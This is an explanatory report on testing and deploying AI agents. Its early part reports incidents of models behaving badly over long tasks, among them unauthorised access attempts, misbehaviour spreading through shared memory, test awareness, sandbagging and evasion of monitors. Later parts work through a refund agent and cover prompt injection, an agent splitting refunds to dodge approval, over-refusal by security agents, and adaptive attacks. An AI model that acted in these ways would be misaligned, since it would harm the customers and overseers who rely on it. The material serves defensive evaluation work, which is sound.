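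The important condition here was time. A model cannot persist for an hour in a ten-minute test, however many such tests are run. The incidents also showed that safeguards that judge each action separately are not enough for such long tasks.

OpenAI paused access and built adversarial tests from the incidents. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it until the user has checked it.

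To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. One of these was a failed attempt to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason, which some readers may not consider low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the following weeks.

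This example shows convincingly how incidents can improve tests, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many other failures remain. OpenAI published no rates from before and after the changes. It also designed the new safeguards after studying the incidents, then tested them on situations from the same period of use, so the safeguards might do worse on a new kind of failure. The clean weeks after access resumed are reassuring only about the conditions that arose during those weeks.

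### When a model changes after its audit

An audit before release describes a model as it is on that day. The weights usually stay the same afterwards, but the model's inputs can change in ways that alter its behaviour. An agent may read notes from its earlier sessions, code that other agents have written, or web pages about itself. If it misbehaves once and leaves traces in a file that other agents read, they may continue the misbehaviour. For a period, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, and this behaviour may have spread partly through public posts.

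According to Anthropic, a narrow trigger could lead to bad behaviour across many sessions only if the trigger were reliably present in many similar situations, or if the first misbehaving session had considerable control over what later sessions read. Shared memory can provide that control. The model that went undetected in Anthropic's audit behaved normally in a fresh session and badly only after repeated use of one memory file. A series of fresh tests would miss this kind of change over time.

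This route to misalignment may require less skill than hiding bad aims throughout training and testing, because the model may have nothing to hide until after release. The main argument against worrying about it yet is that current models are poor at long, stealthy plans, so people would probably notice a model deliberately trying to influence others. That argument will weaken as models improve. It also doesn't apply to accidental spread, although accidental misbehaviour is more likely to be noticed.

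An audit therefore becomes less reassuring over time unless someone keeps checking. Suppose a clean audit leaves a 0.5% chance of a serious flaw, and each month of use adds a 0.2% chance that one develops. After a year, the chance of a serious flaw is about 2.9%, mostly from changes that no audit before release could have caught. The monthly figure is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. But the example shows why repeating an audit when the model gets a new tool or a larger memory might achieve more than raising the audit's catch rate from 90% to 99%.

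### Why Anthropic relies on more than tests

Anthropic published another risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also accepts in the report that behavioural tests could be weaker evidence of alignment if models are aware of being tested. Business Standard describes related concerns that models may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities and may understand more about how people monitor them than researchers believe.

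Anthropic's methods for measuring whether models recognise tests are imperfect, so the company could wrongly conclude that more realistic tests had solved the problem. It therefore wants to keep arguments for safety that would hold even if models recognised every test, such as evidence from monitoring models in real use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considered Anthropic's report moderately good news, provided that the company had not silently left out the worst. Outsiders have to make a similar assumption about much of this evidence, because Anthropic collects it.

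In the April update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on monitored use by its staff, which it regards as immune to test awareness because the work is real. It acknowledged that this work is less varied and less adversarial than its audits, so the audits have to cover extreme situations. To check whether test awareness was affecting the audits, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to it. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic had no direct evidence that this technique would expose a hidden flaw, and it didn't use the technique in its most realistic audits.

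Monitoring real work may also miss some misbehaviour. A model that knows its developer monitors internal use could behave well there and differently with outside customers, even if it never mistakes the work for a test.

Monitoring can also miss things. Anthropic argues that it would probably get more than one chance to catch a model that tried to do serious harm. If the model acts with probability p at each of n independent opportunities, the chance that it acts exactly once is

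P(exactly one attempt) = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the model acts exactly once in n opportunities is highest when p, its chance of acting at each opportunity, is 1/n. Even then, that chance is only about 37% when n is large. The chance that the model never acts is also about 37%, and the chance that it acts at least twice is about 26%. If it acts at all, the chance that it does so only once is therefore about 58%, so Anthropic's monitors would often have only one chance to catch it.

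The chance of detection depends on the attempt. Anthropic's current monitor caught all five attempts from an internal exercise, but almost none of those that used the best strategy found by a METR employee, who had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses without being told about them.

Searching past records has similar limits. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, it discovered that the search had left out a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January.

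## What new risks does an application add to the model it is built on?

An application built on a model adds ways to do harm that no earlier audit of the model could have found. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. The developer's safety report on the model may be thorough, but the auditors could not have known that strangers would write to this agent, that the order records would include home addresses, or that the agent could pay out £500 without anyone's approval.

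As the builder of the application, the shop made all these choices: who uses the model, which data and tools it has, and what it may do without approval. They determine how much harm a mistake does. A model that misreads one date in 500 does little harm when it summarises newsletters, but in the shop the same mistake could deny a customer a refund they were entitled to. The developer's report still helps the shop to choose a model, since one that often exceeded its permissions in tests would be a poor choice for handling money. But nobody can work out from the report how much harm the shop's agent will do, or even how often it will go wrong, since a model's behaviour also depends on its configuration.

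### What each part of an application makes possible

The shop first writes a system prompt, which might tell the agent to refund customers whose parcels arrive late. The agent has to interpret this instruction and might refund a whole order because one of five items came a day late. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives a more dangerous example. An agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts.

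A system prompt can also leak. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes "hidden context exposure" in its top ten risks for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). The system prompt is part of that hidden context, so it should not contain passwords or anything else that would do damage if a customer read it.

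To let the agent answer questions, the shop gives it documents to search, such as the returns policy. If nobody deletes last year's policy, the agent may quote it accurately and still mislead the customer. If the documents include old complaints, a reply to one customer may contain another's name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may also ignore the documents and answer from what the model learned in training, often without any sign of this in the answer.

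An agent with memory can save notes for later conversations. Suppose a customer writes that a manager has exempted her from returning faulty goods, and the agent saves this as a fact. If she lied, misremembered or meant something else, all her later conversations start from a false premise. Without memory, the error would have affected only the first conversation. If the agent uses the same notes for all customers, one email could change how it treats all of them.

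Some tools let the agent change records or pay out money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that "excessive agency", the risk that an application with too much power takes damaging actions, has risen from sixth to third on OWASP's list. Excessive agency has three main causes, all of which could affect the shop. Its refund tool might also be able to change a customer's bank details (excessive functionality), accept any amount (excessive permissions) and pay without approval (excessive autonomy). The shop can fix each of these without changing the model.

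Connecting the agent to other agents lets a failure spread. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company's support agent uses another supplier's scheduling component, which has broad access that the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who takes control of the component can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. When several agents contribute to a wrong payment, investigators may also struggle to tell which one made the mistake.

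Finally, people can be harmed just by believing what the agent tells them. A customer who reads that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the limit is 30, may lose her money. OWASP calls this risk "misinformation" and ranks it seventh, up from ninth, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it is among the top risks by number of recorded incidents.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

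Anyone can email the shop, so an attacker can hide instructions to its agent in an email. This is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so.

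SQL injection is an older attack, in which someone types a database command into an ordinary form field on a web page. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the builder's instructions and a stranger's email as one string of tokens.

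Developers can train models to prioritise the application builder's instructions, and builders can mark outside text as data. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks nobody may ever be able to rule out successful attacks. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword the same instruction endlessly. Attackers can also keep trying until one email works, and then reuse it.

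Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an attacker can trick it into using privileges the attacker lacks. David C regards a language model as a deputy that can always be confused, so he advises builders to limit the damage from a successful attack. If the shop's agent can call a tool, the shop should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to that tool.

He also recommends that, while a model is processing text from someone, it have no more privileges than that person. A customer may see only her own orders, so the agent's lookup tool should return only those orders while the agent reads her email. Ordinary software has to enforce this limit. It also has to verify who sent the email, because people can forge the sender's address.

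The rule is harder to follow when the agent needs more authority than the person writing to it. For example, the shop's agent has to issue refunds, which customers can't do themselves. The shop could let the agent submit only a refund request, which ordinary software checks against the order and the returns policy before paying. Some decisions would still depend on the model, such as whether a photo shows a broken vase, and an attacker could try to influence those. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the builder can't accept the remaining risk.

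It is unclear how often such attacks succeed in practice. Security practitioners have put prompt injection first on OWASP's list three times in a row, but a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible, but there would also be few recorded incidents if few attackers had tried. An agent that pays out money in response to emails gives attackers an obvious motive, so the shop has good reason to follow the practitioners' ranking.

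### Four causes of the same loss

Suppose the agent pays £80 to a customer who was not entitled to it. There are at least four ways this could have happened:

- **Honest error:** the agent misread the delivery date.
- **Misbehaviour by the model:** the agent knew that refunds above £50 needed approval, and made two payments of £40 to avoid waiting.
- **An attack:** someone hid an instruction to approve the refund in a courier's notice that the customer forwarded.
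- **Misuse by the user:** the customer falsely claimed that the parcel had never arrived, and the agent applied the policy correctly.

The shop loses £80 each time, but each loss needs a different remedy. A more capable model might misread fewer dates, and a better-aligned one might wait for approval. Neither would necessarily detect the customer's lie, which might have fooled an employee too. The cause also affects how well past failure rates predict future ones. Accidental errors on ordinary emails are likely to continue at a similar rate as long as the kinds of email and the configuration stay the same. Attacks and fraud can increase suddenly because people repeat what works and tell others about it.

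Some cases have more than one cause. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to apply an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The insider misused the agent, but the company had also given it permission to delete logs it had no need to touch. Builders should therefore record the event, such as a deleted log, and investigate the causes afterwards. If they record only attacks, they will miss identical damage from other causes.

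### Judging an agent by what it was authorised to do

A grader who reads only the agent's messages can't tell whether an £80 refund was acceptable, because that depends on what the shop allowed and what the customer asked for. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, build a general argument on this point. Harmful content, such as instructions for a crime, is harmful in itself, so a model can avoid the harm by refusing to write it. The harm in an action often lies in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority someone granted. They propose that a good action should meet three conditions:

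- **Competence:** it accomplishes what the user intended.
- **Restraint:** auth(a) ⊆ A, which means that the authority used by action a lies within the granted authority, A.
- **Resistance:** it does not follow an attacker's instructions.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a £20 scarf, and the agent refunds her whole £120 order. The agent would pass a test that scores only whether it refuses harmful requests and complies with harmless ones. It has also done what she asked, since she has her £20 back, but it has failed on restraint by refunding £100 more than she requested.

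Li and Zhao cite an earlier study in which even leading models, with no attacker involved, used only the authority they needed on fewer than 15% of requests. One reason is that powerful tools are often easier to call. A tool that refunds one item needs an order number, an item and an amount, while a tool that refunds the whole order needs only the order number. The shop can avoid this problem by not giving the agent the broader tool.

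Li and Zhao also argue that training a model to reject attacks can make an agent less safe. In an experiment they cite, an agent received an outsider's request to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by deleting a real user. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist prompt injection complied in 78% of such attacks, apparently because the attacks contained none of the phrases it had learned to associate with danger. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Li and Zhao conclude that software outside the model should keep a record of what the agent may do, and should permit, narrow or block each proposed action, or refer it to a person.

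Their case for outside checks is strong, because a payment system that rejects refunds above £50 will reject them however badly the model has misunderstood the situation. Their explanation of why training fails is less convincing. They say the model never sees what authority it has, but a builder can state this in the system prompt. The model may still ignore the statement, which is a good reason to enforce the limit elsewhere, but this doesn't show that training can't make the model more likely to respect it.

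They also go too far in treating outside checks as a reason to remove defensive training. The payment system would approve a false claim for £30 because it is within the £50 limit. They want the outside software to check where an instruction came from as well, but they list tracking this through several steps of tool use as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a model's own ability to recognise a suspicious request remains useful for actions within its limits.

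An experiment on security agents, which look for flaws in software and often do work that resembles an attack, gives further reason not to rely on refusal rates. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested four open models, and versions of them that other people had altered to refuse less, on 30 small, authorised tasks. Each version tried every task five times. Neither the original nor the altered version of the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, ever refused, but the original succeeded in 0.7% of runs and the altered version in 14.0%.

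The altered version named the relevant piece of code about twice as often as the original and supported its reports with better evidence. It also did better on ordinary programming tasks, so the difference wasn't specific to security. Even when told that the work was authorised and defensive, the original model failed all 50 runs on a subset of ten tasks. David and Gervais conclude that visible refusal was "only one small part of the behavior".

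Their results don't show that removing safety training makes agents better. The altered versions of two other models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded less often than the originals, and the altered Llama mostly failed to use its tools properly. In two of the four pairs, the altered version took unsafe actions, in 3.3% of runs for one and 5.3% for the other. All the models were fairly small and rarely succeeded, and the alterations may have changed more than refusals. David and Gervais say that real systems still need aligned models as well as outside checks, and following that advice is safer for a builder than removing the model's defences.

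### What the official and professional guidance asks of builders

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners offer the broadest advice. They ask organisations to work out how an attacker might exploit an agent, give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and require human approval for important decisions. They also recommend starting with little autonomy and increasing it gradually, and keeping agents from altering the logs of their own actions.

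Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Taken literally, this would rule out the shop's agent, which handles money and home addresses. The shop could come closer to the advice by having staff approve every refund and reply. But the reviews would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. The builder has to decide which actions a person should review, and that depends on its own business.

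In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that build or operate agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency wants these organisations to isolate agents from other systems, supervise them and tightly control their access, and that formal guidance will follow. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* reports that the NCSC also asks organisations to consider how much autonomy an agent needs and not to rely solely on built-in safeguards. David C's earlier post covers only prompt injection, so a builder who followed all of it would still have to deal with outdated policies and dishonest customers.

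OWASP publishes one list of risks for language-model applications and another for agents. The agent list, which drew on more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025), starts with attackers changing an agent's goal, agents misusing legitimate tools, and agents reusing or leaking credentials (TechRepublic, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*). For its latest list on language-model applications, OWASP (2026) compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help builders enforce limits while an agent is running. Li and Zhao recommend enforcing limits in this way.

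These lists can help the shop notice risks it has forgotten, but it can't learn which risk is greatest in its own application from a ranking across many. For example, OWASP ranks "unbounded consumption", where an application uses too much computing power, above misinformation. Misinformation may still be the greater risk for the shop, because it can limit its computing bill with a quota, while thousands of customers may rely on its agent's answers about returns.

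### Mapping the risks of the refund agent

A builder can find the risks of a particular application in five steps:

1. List what the application could damage and who could come to harm.
2. Trace every input to every action that it could influence.
3. Mark the inputs that outsiders can write and the actions that nobody can undo.
4. Describe each unwanted outcome as an event that someone could observe.
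5. Rank the events by severity and exposure, which means the number of occasions on which they could happen.

The shop's agent could damage the company's finances, its order records and its customers' trust. It could also harm people, including some who may never write to it. For example, if a woman has moved away from a violent former partner, the agent could put her in danger by telling him where her last parcel went.

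To trace the paths, the shop lists five inputs (the system prompt, emails, order records, the returns policy and saved notes) and four actions (looking up an order, replying, issuing a refund and saving a note). This gives 20 combinations. Some are obvious, such as an email that leads to a refund, but others are easy to miss. For example, customers can type delivery instructions when they place an order, and the shop stores these in the order record. The agent reads them whenever it looks up the order, so a customer's text can influence a refund through the shop's own database.

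The shop should therefore treat delivery instructions as untrusted, along with emails and any notes the agent bases on them. It can trust the system prompt and the returns policy as long as only authorised staff can edit them. The shop cannot take back a reply once a customer has read it, and it may never recover a refund from a fraudster. Looking up an order changes nothing by itself, but the agent can pass on what it found in its next reply. The most dangerous cases are those in which untrusted text leads the agent to make a payment or to include private data in a reply.

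The unwanted outcomes have to be specific enough to count. A person or program can check whether a reply contains details of an order that its recipient did not place, whereas "the agent leaks data" is too vague to check. Some outcomes leave no clear trace, such as a customer lying about a missing parcel, but the shop can still count refunds for parcels reported missing that the courier recorded as delivered. This count will include refunds to some honest customers whose parcels were stolen after delivery, so the shop shouldn't treat every case as fraud.

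For the ranking, suppose the shop receives 20,000 emails and issues 1,500 refunds a month. The expected harm from each kind of event is

expected harm per month = N × r × s

where N is the number of occasions on which the event could happen, r is the share of those occasions on which it does, and s is the harm each time. If 1% of the 1,500 refunds are £40 too high, the shop loses £600 a month. The shop doesn't know r before it has tested the agent, but it can already estimate N and s. It also has to compare unlike harms. No exchange rate between pounds and physical danger is beyond dispute, but most people would put a leaked address above a loss that the shop can afford.

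Past rates don't predict attacks well, so the shop should also work out the most it could lose. If the payment system limits the agent to 200 refunds a day of up to £50 each, an attacker who fully controls the agent can take at most £10,000 a day. The shop can reduce this maximum by lowering either limit, however the model behaves.

The table ranks eight events for the shop, mainly by severity. The monthly figures are invented, and the last column gives a limit that ordinary software or staff can enforce.

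| Unwanted event | Possible causes | Occasions per month | Harm | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply contains details of an order that the recipient did not place | Attack, misuse, honest error | 600 emails from an address that doesn't match the order | Possible physical danger; nobody can undo it | The lookup tool returns only the verified customer's orders |
| A refund goes to an account that did not pay for the order | Attack, honest error | 1,500 refunds | Up to £10,000 a day; hard to recover | The refund tool can pay only the original account |
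| Refunds for an order exceed what the customer paid | Attack, honest error | 1,500 refunds | Up to £10,000 a day; hard to recover | The payment system rejects the excess |
| The agent splits a refund to avoid the £50 approval limit | Misbehaviour, attack | 200 refunds above £50 | Staff lose control of large refunds | Software applies the limit to the total for each order |
| A saved note grants an exception that no employee approved | Attack, misuse, honest error | 1,000 saved notes | Wrong decisions until someone deletes the note | Only staff can record exceptions |
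| A refund covers a "missing" parcel that the courier recorded as delivered | Misuse | 300 claims | The price of an order; the same people may try again | Staff review repeated claims |
| A reply gives a returns deadline that differs from the current policy | Honest error | 4,000 questions about returns | A customer may lose a refund; the shop can put this right if it finds out | Software inserts the correct deadline |
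| A reply confirms a refund that the agent never issued | Misbehaviour, honest error | 1,500 confirmations | A customer waits for money; easy to correct | Software sends the confirmation after payment |

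## How can a developer test an application before release and check it afterwards?

The online shop now has a list of eight unwanted events, each with a limit that software or staff can enforce. Before the agent answers customers, the shop needs to know how often the agent would cause each event and whether the limits work. The shop can learn a lot about both without paying out any money.

### Testing the whole application without real refunds

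The shop should test the exact configuration it plans to release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this, along with starting each trial from a clean environment so that one trial can't affect the next. In some of Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records from earlier trials. Real customers will write to an agent that has saved months of notes, so before most tests the shop can reset the agent's memory to a realistic set of notes rather than emptying it. It should also run some tests as a series of emails, without resetting the memory between them, to catch failures that build up over time.

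The test version of the refund tool can record a payment in a copy of the order database and return the same message as the real tool. Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, tests its support agents in a similar way. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how simulated customers write to the agent while software intercepts its tool calls and returns invented results. These results have to be consistent, so if the agent looks up an order twice, the status shouldn't change unless something has happened in between. Tools that only read information, such as a search of the returns policy, can stay connected to the real system.

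This method doesn't test the real payment system, so the shop has to check that system's limits separately, without the model. A programmer can request a £51 refund without approval, a refund to a new account and a 201st refund in one day, and confirm that the system rejects all three. Ordinary software usually responds the same way to the same request, so a few well-chosen requests can reveal more about a limit than thousands of conversations in which the agent never tries to exceed it.

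When grading conversations, the grader should check what the agent did as well as what it told the customer. Anthropic notes that an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. It also advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. That is sensible for most tasks, but the shop should require a fixed order for identity checks, because an agent that reveals an order before verifying the customer ends in the same state as one that verifies her first, so a check of the final state would miss the mistake.

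The tests also need to include customers who are owed a refund. Otherwise an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

### How many conversations are enough?

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. That is enough during development to see whether a change had a large effect, but 50 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent makes wrongful refunds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the shop needs about 30,000 conversations with no wrongful refund, by the rule of three. If there is one wrongful refund, the shop needs about 47,000 conversations in total, with no second one.

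Producing that many conversations is feasible. Nubank's simulator generated 100 in under ten minutes on average, so 30,000 would take about two days. Making them different enough is harder. If the simulator builds all 30,000 from 300 scenarios, the shop learns little about how the application would handle any other scenario.

The shop should also ask whether the answer is worth the effort. With 20,000 emails a month, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means two wrongful refunds, or at most £100 if each is under the £50 limit. The shop could probably accept a much looser bound on that loss. But it should test situations that could reveal a customer's address to someone else more heavily than their share of traffic suggests, because even two such disclosures a month would be unacceptable.

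Suppose emails containing hidden instructions make up 0.5% of traffic. If the agent handles 600 different emails of this type without a failure, its failure rate on them is probably below 0.5%. Their contribution to the overall rate is then at most

0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%, or 2.5 failures per 100,000 emails

The shop would need a random sample of about 120,000 emails to include 600 of this type. The table applies the same calculation to four more situations, using shares from the invented monthly figures in the risk table.

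| Situation | Share of emails | Failure | Clean tests | Highest plausible contribution per 100,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email contains hidden instructions | 0.5% | The agent follows them | 600 | 2.5 |
| The sender's address doesn't match the order | 3% | The reply includes details of the order | 3,000 | 3 |
| The customer is owed more than £50 | 1% | The agent splits the refund to avoid approval | 600 | 5 |
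| The agent saves a note | 5% | The note grants an exception that no employee approved | 600 | 25 |
| The customer asks about returns | 20% | The reply gives the wrong deadline | 1,000 | 60 |

Testing by type still requires tests of ordinary emails. Emails without hidden instructions make up 99.5% of the traffic, and even after 3,000 tests with no wrongful refunds, they could still cause them at a rate of about 100 per 100,000. The shop can tolerate that uncertainty for small refunds because it has focused its testing on the events that would do more harm.

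### Why clean tests say little about attackers who adapt

The limit of 2.5 per 100,000 assumes that future attacks will resemble the 600 test emails and will stay at 0.5% of traffic. Attackers can make both assumptions false. If one of them finds an email that always works and shares it, and the shop receives 200 copies in a month, the rate of wrongful refunds rises to about 1,000 per 100,000. That is 400 times the limit, even though the agent hasn't changed.

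In two studies, attacks succeeded much more often when they were adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested a defence that had let through 2% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. The defence let through 96% of attacks developed by searching for its weaknesses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for one small model. The most successful attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when attacks were fixed, and 41.8% when they could be revised after each result.

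Recent models are also vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker could make the most queries. If the shop hires people to attack its agent, it should report the number of attempts along with the result, because a real attacker may be willing to make more.

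Limits enforced outside the model have worked better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups in which the attacker tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's own code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But this filter's task was fairly easy, since software can search a reply for a known secret. The shop can write equally exact rules for the account that receives a refund and for the total paid on an order, but not for whether a photo shows a broken vase.

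For decisions that depend on the model's judgement, the spending cap has to limit the loss. The shop issues about 50 refunds a day, but its cap of 200 would let an attacker take up to £10,000 a day. A cap of 100 would halve that to £5,000 and still allow twice the normal number of refunds. When the agent reaches the cap, staff can take over refunds and find out why.

### Checking the grader against people

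Software can grade many of the tests by comparing payments and replies with the order records. Other failures take judgement to detect, such as a reply that implies a refund is on its way without promising it. Before the shop uses a model to grade these, it has to compare the model's grades with people's.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank checks its automated graders against human labels. Three analysts who know the bank's procedures label each conversation, and the majority decides. One grader assessed how the bank's agent verified customers' input. With a short handwritten prompt, it agreed with the analysts in 68.9% of cases, while always giving the most common answer would have agreed in 77.8%. After software rewrote the prompt using the analysts' explanations, agreement rose to 88.9%. A grader for checks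 of delivery data improved from 58.1% to only 73.0%.

These results are a good reason to distrust an untested grader, but they are less precise than they look. Nubank had 90 labelled conversations for the first grader and kept 30% of them, or 27, for the final test. An accuracy of 88.9% means 24 correct verdicts, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 98%. The published margin of error is zero because it covers only variation between repeated runs on the same conversations.

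A useless grader can also have high overall accuracy. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, a grader that passes everything is 99.9% accurate. The shop should therefore measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests labelling about ten good and ten bad replies first, then using the remaining labels where they would narrow the margin of error most. When failures are rare, that usually means labelling more good replies, because false alarms distort the result most. The shop can still add bad replies to the labelled set without biasing the corrected rate, provided they are as hard for the grader to recognise as natural ones.

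The standard for a grader also depends on how well people agree with one another. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes tests of Sidekick, an assistant for merchants. At least three experts labelled each conversation in a sample from real use, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69. Shopify revised its grader's prompt until the grader's agreement with people rose from 0.02, barely better than chance, to 0.61.

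People can also agree on a wrong label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in human labels carry over into the estimate of the grader's accuracy. If the shop's staff overlook a misleading phrase, a grader that also overlooks it will seem correct. The shop can catch some of these errors by comparing a sample of the labels with the payment records.

### Using real emails before the agent can act

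The shop can take a random sample of recent emails that its employees answered and replay them in the test environment, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT conversations. But each customer's second message was a response to an employee, and may make no sense after a different reply from the agent. Shopify avoids this problem with a simulated merchant, which takes the goal from a real conversation and pursues it in a conversation with the new version of the assistant.

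Simulated customers can be unrealistic too. In Nubank's real conversations, 89.0% of customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of simulated customers. Alcobaça and colleagues also compared the simulator's failure scores with production scores for four released versions of one agent. The simulator's scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two, and were off by about 12 percentage points for one version. The correlation was 0.74, which could easily arise by chance with only four versions. A simpler simulator with similar background information did worse, ranking the best version last. A developer should therefore check a simulator against real results before using it to choose between versions.

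Replaying customers' emails also creates a privacy risk. Nubank removes or masks direct identifiers and sensitive financial details, limits who can see the logs and for how long, and records access. Its contracts forbid outside model providers from training on its data. The shop should do the same, but it should replace names and addresses with invented ones, used consistently, rather than with blanks. If every address is blank, the agent can't reveal one customer's address to another, and the test will miss the most serious event on the list.

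The agent can also process live emails without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends such a "shadow deployment" for high-risk uses. For six weeks, the shop's agent could draft a reply and propose a refund for every email, about 30,000 in total, while employees continued to answer customers. Software could compare the agent's proposed refunds with those the employees made, and people would read only the cases where they differed. They would miss cases where the agent and the employee made the same mistake. A shadow deployment also can't show how customers would respond to the agent, and attackers have little reason to target an agent that can't pay them.

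The shop can then let the agent propose refunds for staff to approve. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a similar progression, in which a system first records how employees work, then makes proposals for them to approve, and then automates selected steps while people handle the uncertain ones. The number of rejected proposals is informative only if staff read the proposals. The shop can check this by inserting a few that it knows are wrong and counting how many of them the staff catch.

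### Starting with a small share of customers

Nubank used its graders to exclude unpromising versions of its card-delivery agent, then launched each remaining version to 1% of traffic before increasing the share. The agent passes a conversation to a person when it lacks data or has low confidence in its answer.

Releasing to a small share of traffic is more informative for a large bank than for the shop. One per cent of the shop's traffic is 200 emails a month, so a month without failures rules out only failure rates above 1.5%. At 5% of traffic, it rules out rates above 0.3%. A small release helps the shop mainly by limiting how many customers are affected by a common failure that the tests missed. Limited use served a similar purpose at OpenAI, which could pause its long-running model after staff saw failures that its tests had missed.

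The *Risk-based test framework* recommends choosing in advance the results that would stop a limited release. The shop could set three rules:

- One reply that reveals another customer's order stops the release immediately.
- One refund to an account that didn't pay for the order also stops it, because the payment system should have made this impossible.
- Six or more wrong deadlines in 200 answers about returns stop it until the shop has found the cause.

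The third rule allows for chance. If the agent gets 1% of deadlines wrong, which the shop might tolerate at first, it has about a 2% chance of making six or more mistakes in 200 answers. If it gets 5% wrong, that chance is about 94%. At 5% of traffic, the shop would receive 200 questions about deadlines in a month.

Managers who want the launch to succeed will find it harder to explain away a failure if the rules were written down beforehand. The shop also has to decide who can switch the agent off, and keep enough staff to answer the emails if someone does.

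### What to do with little or no traffic

A new shop with 100 emails a month would need 25 years to collect 30,000. But at that volume, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 emails would happen about once every eight years. The shop can accept not knowing the exact rate of minor failures. For serious ones, it can limit the agent's permissions and have someone read every reply before it is sent, which is manageable at three or four emails a day.

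Without past emails, the shop can ask people who have worked in customer service to write test emails, and use simulated customers to vary them. Public chats are a poor substitute. Sheahan and Carroll found that replaying public chats reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, but their forecasts were much less accurate for misbehaviour related to agents' work. As traffic grows, the shop can replace the test emails with real ones and give the agent more freedom if the results support it.

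### Measuring misbehaviour in the logs

After release, software can compare every refund with its order. For failures that require judgement, staff can read a random sample of conversations each month, along with every conversation the grader flags. The shop should estimate its overall failure rate from the random sample alone, because the flagged conversations contain far more failures than usual.

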